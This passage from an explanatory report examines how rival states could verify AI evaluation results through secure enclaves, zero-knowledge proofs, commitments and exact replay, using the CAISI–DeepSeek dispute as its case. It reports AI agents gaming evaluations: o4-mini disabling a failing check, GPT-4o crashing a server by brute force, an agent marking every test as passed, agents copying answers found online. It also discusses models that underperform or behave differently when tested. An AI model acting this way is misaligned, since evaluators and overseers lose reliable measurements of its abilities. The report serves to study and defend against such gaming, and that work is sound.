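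According to Baker and colleagues, UK AISI has used such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

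Rival states also have to trust whoever controls the signing keys. A Chinese verifier might doubt an attestation from an American chip, and an American verifier might doubt one from a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could revoke and replace the chip maker's keys, but this would not reveal a backdoor in the chip.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working example of an evaluation in an enclave. It has three steps:

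1. **Preparation.** The developer can send the encrypted model to an enclave, which compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends encrypted weights to a new enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
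3. **Use.** Another enclave offers the model to users. It stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the audited model. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score.

The last step shows a user that the answer came from the model the auditor tested. It provides no evidence about other models that the developer runs outside such enclaves.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke a toxic reply). They compared the prototype with two ordinary CPU set-ups and with a GPU that ran the model in 16 bits.

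| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, a CPU with an enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure they report, 21.7 times, is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and the enclave roughly doubles the CPU's price because it needs a larger machine. They expect that using GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

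The prototype is too slow for reasoning models. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 30,000-token answer would take about four and a half hours, and 198 such answers would take more than five weeks.

The MMLU scores also show how an attestation differs from a replay. The three CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model with the same listed seed, yet their scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling. An enclave would have signed any of these scores, because it certifies how a result was produced, not that it can be reproduced. A verifier replaying the audit later would also need the individual answers, which the enclave would have to save in encrypted form.

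The design assumes that Amazon, which makes the enclave and runs the cloud service, is honest. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This would make a result harder to fake, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because an attacker would need to break only one of the enclaves.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking one enclave and a 5% chance of breaking the other, and that these chances are independent. The attacker must break both to fake both results, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. Breaking either enclave is enough to steal the weights, so the probability of theft is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%.

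### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the weight holder show that a model with the committed weights produced a given answer from a given prompt, without revealing the weights. The verifier can check the proof without a GPU, a trusted chip or a replay.

The prover makes such a proof by translating every operation in the model into equations. A false step breaks at least one equation, and the verifier checks a short proof that they all hold. The equations use whole numbers, so the proof normally covers an integer version of the model. For a run on ordinary floating-point kernels, the equations would also have to reproduce every rounding step, so the proof would take more computation. The evaluator would therefore do better to use integer arithmetic from the start, much as with Karim's engine.

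zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, was an early system for large language models. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, give its cost for LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, as 803 seconds to make a proof and just under 4 seconds to check it. They put the inference itself at about 10 seconds, so the proof took about 80 times as long. At one such proof per question, GPQA-Diamond would take about 44 hours, and long reasoning answers would take far longer.

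Computational demands were still a serious obstacle in 2026. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* described zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. It described homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, as impractical by several orders of magnitude.

A dispute may need only a few proofs, however. Proving 20 answers marked wrong would take about four and a half hours at zkLLM's speed.

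### TensorCommitments

Baser and colleagues reduce the work by checking only part of the computation. The server saves the model's intermediate values, finds a polynomial that passes through them and publishes a short commitment to it. The verifier then picks some of the values, and the server must prove that they are the ones it committed to.

The proof uses a fact about division. Suppose the values are 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, so the polynomial is f(X) = 2X + 1. To prove that the value at position 2 is 5, the server subtracts 5 and divides by X − 2:

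f(X) − 5 = 2X − 4 = 2(X − 2).

Suppose the committed polynomial is 2X + 1 and the server claims that its value at X = 2 is 5. Subtracting 5 gives 2X − 4, which is divisible by X − 2. If the server claimed 6 instead, the subtraction would give 2X − 5, which isn't divisible by X − 2. The verifier can check the division through the commitment without seeing the whole polynomial.

Baser and colleagues save time by arranging the values in a multidimensional grid instead of a line. With 4,096 values, moving from one dimension to two cut the time to find the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. After a 10-second run of LLaMA2-13B, the server prepared its proof in 0.1 seconds, and the verifier checked it in 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The method detected 96% of the attacks tested, compared with 83% for TOPLOC.

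TensorCommitments reduces the computation needed for checking but doesn't keep the weights secret from the verifier, which needs them to recompute selected values. The verifier checks these values only within a tolerance.

The guarantee is statistical. If the verifier checks an altered layer with probability p, and then samples k of its values, of which a fraction ρ are wrong by more than the tolerance, it detects the change with a probability of at least

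p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k],

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and k = 100, this is only about 32%. When attackers knew how the verifier chose layers, between 4 and 11% of the attacks that changed the output escaped detection, depending on how random the choice was. The system also relies on secret numbers from a one-time set-up, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Rival states would have to generate them jointly.

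### What the treaty proposals say about replay

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated comparing hashes between evaluation and deployment as moderately feasible and one to four years away. They say a verifier doing a partial re-run must get "the same results", but they don't specify whether this means the same scores, text or bits, and they don't discuss bitwise replay of evaluations. They do suggest that, to show that a model came from a declared training run, a verifier could repeat part of the training and compare the hash of the resulting weights with that of the model in use. This would require bitwise replay of the training, because a single rounding difference would make the hashes disagree.

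Harack and colleagues propose that the developer commit to a record of each model output before the verifier chooses which ones to check. They consider attestation a quick but less robust way to check them, and zero-knowledge proofs more robust but too slow to use at scale. They mention exact replay only briefly, as one of the more thorough checks a verifier could make after a run. Replay would mean running a full copy of the model with the same random seed, which they describe as difficult but possible.

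Baker and colleagues discuss it in the most detail. They separate two questions: whether an output came from the declared model, and whether that model has the properties an agreement requires. Re-running the model addresses the first question. Their main proposal needs only approximately reproducible results, but in an appendix they list six obstacles to exact replay, with a remedy for each, and conclude that exact replay is feasible.

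The obstacles to exact replay are random sampling, expert routing that depends on the batch, rounding errors that depend on the order of addition, overflow, different rounding rules, and hardware faults. A paper from July 2025 recommends replaying whole batches to deal with routing, and its simplest solution for rounding is to convert the model to integers. Two months later, Thinking Machines released kernels that keep the order of floating-point additions constant.

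They also point out that the order of addition can change the result even with integers. Suppose a machine stores numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces any larger result with 127. Then (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, but 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. Order doesn't matter if the machine instead wraps around on overflow, continuing from −128 after 127.

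## Which kinds of skewing does a replay catch or miss?

If the record is complete, the kernels are deterministic, and both sides trust the machine that holds the weights, a replay that matches every answer bit for bit shows that the evaluator reported the recorded run truthfully. The evaluator could still have skewed the result, for example by not disclosing other runs or by choosing a test that puts the model at a disadvantage.

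In the table, "caught" means that a full exact replay would produce a mismatch. "With a further record" means that the replay would match, but another deposit or check would reveal the problem.

| Way to skew the result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an answer | Caught | Given the recorded text, the model picks a different token where the edit begins. |
| Running other weights or a quantised copy | Caught | The logits differ from the first token. The developer's hash fixes which weights the verifier loads. |
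| Secretly changing the temperature, filters or token limit | Caught | The sampler picks other tokens, or the recorded answer stops before the agreed limit. |
| Adding a hidden system prompt | Caught | The agreed prompt alone gives different logits. |
| Altering a tool's output before the model reads it | With a further record | The model's replies match. The verifier has to rerun the commands in a copy of the original environment. |
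| Leaving out questions | With a further record | The remaining answers match. A list of questions deposited before the run shows which are missing. |
| Running the test many times and reporting one run | With a further record | The reported run is genuine. The parties need a single registered run and a seed that neither side chose. |
| Altering marks or the answer key | With a further record | Replaying the model leaves the marks unchecked. The verifier needs the deposited key and scoring code to mark the answers again. |
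| Testing a special version of the model | With a further record | The special version gives the same answers again. Its hash has to match that of the released weights. |
| A bug in the scoring code or server settings | Missed | The same code repeats the same error. |
| Choosing benchmarks or questions that favour one side | Missed | The replay uses the same questions. |
| Training on leaked questions | Missed | A model that has learned the answers gives them again. |
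| Weak prompting or a poor agent program | Missed | Both are part of the recorded settings. |
| An agent that finds the answer instead of working it out | Missed | The agent finds it again in the recorded tool outputs. |
| A model that behaves differently when tested | Missed | The replayed prompts contain the same signs of a test. |

An evaluator who expects a replay can often change a method of skewing results that the replay would catch into one it would miss. For example, a replay would expose an evaluator who secretly lowered the token limit to cut a model's reasoning short. But if the evaluator writes the low limit into the agreed settings, the replay matches the original bit for bit, and the other side can only argue that the limit was unfair.

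### True results, selectively reported

Leaving out questions can change a score a lot. A model that gets 178 of 198 questions right scores 89.9%. If the evaluator drops ten of the wrong answers, perhaps blaming server errors, the score rises to 178 out of 188, or 94.7%. With a deposited list, the verifier would see that ten records are missing and could run those questions with the seeds the formula assigns to them.

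Choosing among settings is harder to police, because different settings can produce different scores that are all accurate. OpenAI published figures for its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and changed some of them within hours, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. On one cybersecurity test, the score of an older OpenAI model rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was considering restoring the lower figure. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, its creators measured Astra's score at 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

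Nothing in Forlini's report suggests that OpenAI invented a score, and some of the changes favored its rival Anthropic. OpenAI said that scores vary by a few points with the version of the model, the agent program and the run, and wrote in its announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort". An exact replay could confirm both ARC-AGI-3 scores but couldn't determine which one a buyer or a government should use.

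The same article reports that in 2025 Meta denied boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. A replay with an internal version's weights would match the published results, so the verifier would also have to compare the hash of those weights with the hash of the public weights.

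### Repeating a bug

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the world's best open-source model. Other researchers couldn't reproduce its scores, and some accused him of fraud. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes him admitting that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

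A month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation and new scores. According to VentureBeat (2024), he had found a bug that made the evaluation code mishandle responses from an external service, which inflated the results on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K.

| Benchmark | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
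| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |

An exact replay that reused the evaluation code and the external service's recorded responses would have given 79.7% and 99.2% again. The verifier could have found the bug with less computation by using a separately written scorer to mark the saved answers.

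The bug doesn't obviously explain the smaller changes in the other four scores, which could be noise or something else. A deterministic set-up would have eliminated noise as an explanation. Some users also suspected that the public demonstration of Reflection 70B secretly passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. Replaying the demonstration's answers could have tested this. But critics pointed out that he could have used the intervening month to train a new model that fitted his story. A hash of the weights, deposited with the first scores, would have ruled that out.

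A bug can also be in the server, like the sampling fault that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues list its symptoms, including Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. A replay on the same faulty software would have repeated these errors.

To find such a fault, the verifier has to compare the outputs with those of a separate implementation that it trusts. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar bug by making the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, their scores detected both versions from a modest number of tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed the top-2 version when the honest runs came from several kinds of machine, but a statistic that counted only the largest discrepancies separated faulty from honest batches perfectly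 at 10,000 tokens. Neither method will find a bug that the trusted implementation shares.

### The same weights on different servers

Results can differ greatly when companies run the same model weights on their own servers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Agents depend on tool calls, which are messages in a fixed format that trigger an action by a program. Moonshot AI's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls in the test, while the first attempt with vLLM produced 218.

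The investigation found three faults in how vLLM and the model's files worked together:

- vLLM dropped a setting that tells the prompt template to mark the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's punctuation into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser rejected valid requests if their identifiers weren't in the expected format.

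After Moonshot AI corrected the template, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls and 318 invalid ones. Part of the remaining gap came from software outside the weights. Moonshot AI's service stops the model from calling tools that the request doesn't offer, and vLLM had no such safeguard.

None of these faults involves chance, so with deterministic kernels, a replay of the first attempt would have produced 218 valid calls every time. The comparison with Moonshot AI's service exposed the faults.

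Moonshot AI now routinely makes such comparisons with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which measures how well a provider and the official service agree on which requests need a tool. In November 2025, repeated runs of the official service for one version of K2 scored about 84% on average and never less than 82.71%, so Moonshot AI accepted anything above 80%. Two of 14 other set-ups scored too low, at 69.52% and 50.60%. Another six agreed well enough on when to call a tool, but only 72 to 76% of their calls were valid.

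Users reported odd benchmark scores for a later version, K2 Thinking, and Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Moonshot's full set of checks, which includes long mathematics answers meant to expose cache and quantisation faults, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

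### Genuine transcripts of invalid tests

Even with correct software, an agent can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe CAISI's search of its old logs for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement, even if the model breaks no explicit rule.

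In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of the answer, while in grader gaming it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. When OpenAI's models looked up answers online, the transcripts showed the search, the page and the copied solution. A verifier who replays the model against such a transcript will get the same search and solution, and the scorer will mark the solution correct again.

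CAISI also gives clear examples of grader gaming. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by sending a specially formatted request that exploited a known flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down. In another task, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check instead.

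Successful cheating was rare in most of these logs. Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and about the same share on SWE-Bench Verified. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, it was at least 4.8%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts, or 3.4%. It also describes an agent from the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100% on SWE-Bench Verified by adding code that marked every test as passed.

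Small rates can still matter in a comparison between countries. All the successful cases that CAISI confirmed on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified involved OpenAI models, not DeepSeek's. Five of o4-mini's passes on 498 SWE-Bench tasks came from code that only satisfied the tests, which raised its score by one percentage point. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the models didn't all face the same tasks. But an evaluator who ignored such passes would have favored the American model without altering anything. CAISI's *Background* to the study says that, in general, loopholes penalize models that keep to the intent of the instructions. It also cites a Scale AI test in which blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

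Someone therefore has to read the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how AI reviewers compare each transcript with a list of known tricks for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. An exact replay helps by showing that the model wrote its side of the transcript, so rival reviewers can argue about the same text.

### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

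A transcript usually doesn't show whether a model had seen the questions during training. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and got access to its problems and solutions, as Romer recounts in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. OpenAI then reported that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Romer harshly criticizes the arrangement, but Glazer, who worked on the benchmark at Epoch, thought the score was legitimate. Replaying o3's answers wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the replay would match whether o3 had trained on the solutions or worked them out itself. New questions that nobody outside the evaluator has seen would be a better test.

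A model might also do worse on purpose, or behave better, when a prompt looks like a test. A replay misses this because it sends the same prompt and gets the same response. To look for such behavior, the evaluator has to change the prompt, for example by removing signs that it comes from a benchmark, which makes it a new test. Even then, good behavior is limited evidence. *CheatBench* (2026), which gives agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take those opportunities.

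### What a replay could settle between CAISI and DeepSeek

A matching replay of V4 Pro's runs, followed by regrading of the outputs, would rule out tampering with the model or its answers. It would confirm that the model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified with CAISI's agent program and budget, but it wouldn't explain why DeepSeek got 80.6%.

A fault like the ones in Kimi K2's tool calls could be part of the explanation. A template error that affected only tool calls would have lowered V4 Pro's score on software tasks, but CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond would have missed it because that benchmark doesn't need tools. There is no evidence of such an error, but if there was one, a replay would repeat it and so miss it too. A better test would be to compare how DeepSeek's own service and CAISI's server respond to the same tool-using prompts.

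A deterministic set-up would also make it easier to measure the effect of the budget. With the same seeds, a larger budget changes nothing until an attempt reaches the old limit. CAISI could restore the attempts that ran out of budget, let them continue and count how many succeed. Comparing that count with the gap between the two scores, about 33 of 500 tasks, would show how much of the gap the budget explains. This works only if CAISI saved the state of each environment and the agent program doesn't show the model how much budget is left.

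The larger disagreement, over the eight-month lag, depends mostly on which benchmarks are included and how much weight each gets. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains and, within each domain, to each benchmark. In CAISI's main results, mathematics has three benchmarks, while abstract reasoning and hacking have one each. ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning benchmark, therefore counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. The table averages CAISI's percentages in three ways. These averages only illustrate how much the weights matter, because CAISI's statistical model works differently and covers 16 benchmarks.

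| Method of averaging | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks, without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test | 87.8% | 87.2% | V4 Pro ahead by 0.7 points |
| All nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 72.1% | 76.9% | Opus ahead by 4.8 points |
| All nine, with the five domains weighted equally | 63.1% | 70.7% | Opus ahead by 7.7 points |

On the first six benchmarks, CAISI's scores support DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6, but V4 Pro scores well behind on the other three. CAISI has good reasons to include those three. Both models score above 90% on all three mathematics tests, which leaves little room to tell the models apart, and private questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. A replay can't show whether these reasons justify the weights. It also can't show that CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results,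 though a dated list could if it were published or deposited with DeepSeek.

A replay on a machine that both sides control could confirm V4 Pro's 44% on PortBench, but DeepSeek still couldn't judge whether the secret questions were fair.

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of the benchmark's 285 challenges. A replay could confirm the answers in the subset, but not the estimate for the rest. That estimate assumes that success depends only on a model's general ability and a task's difficulty, so it could be misleading for a model that is unusually weak at one kind of task. CAISI could remove this doubt by running the remaining challenges.

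The lag also depends on the scores of American models. DeepSeek can't replay GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 because their weights are secret. Even if every V4 Pro answer matched perfectly, the American models' scores would remain unchecked unless OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a confidential replay.

### Why replay is still worth having

Choices that a replay misses, such as which tools a model is given, can move a score much further than a few edited answers. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points depending on its tools, while changing four answers on GPQA-Diamond moves the score by two points. A critic could fairly say that replay guards against the kind of skewing that has the smaller effect.

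But a complete record shows most of those choices. DeepSeek can read CAISI's prompts, object to a budget or recalculate the average with other weights, and a third country can judge the arguments. Fabricated outputs are harder to detect because a skilled forger can make them look exactly like real ones. Without a replay, DeepSeek could allege that CAISI had altered the answers, and an honest CAISI could only deny it. A successful replay removes that accusation, and the two sides can then argue about prompts, budgets and benchmarks.

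Replay helps most with tests that outsiders can't run. If CAISI had reported 60% for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, anyone with the weights and enough GPUs could have shown the figure was badly wrong. No outsider could do the same for PortBench, so without a replay, even a large fabrication there might go unnoticed. PortBench is one of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6.
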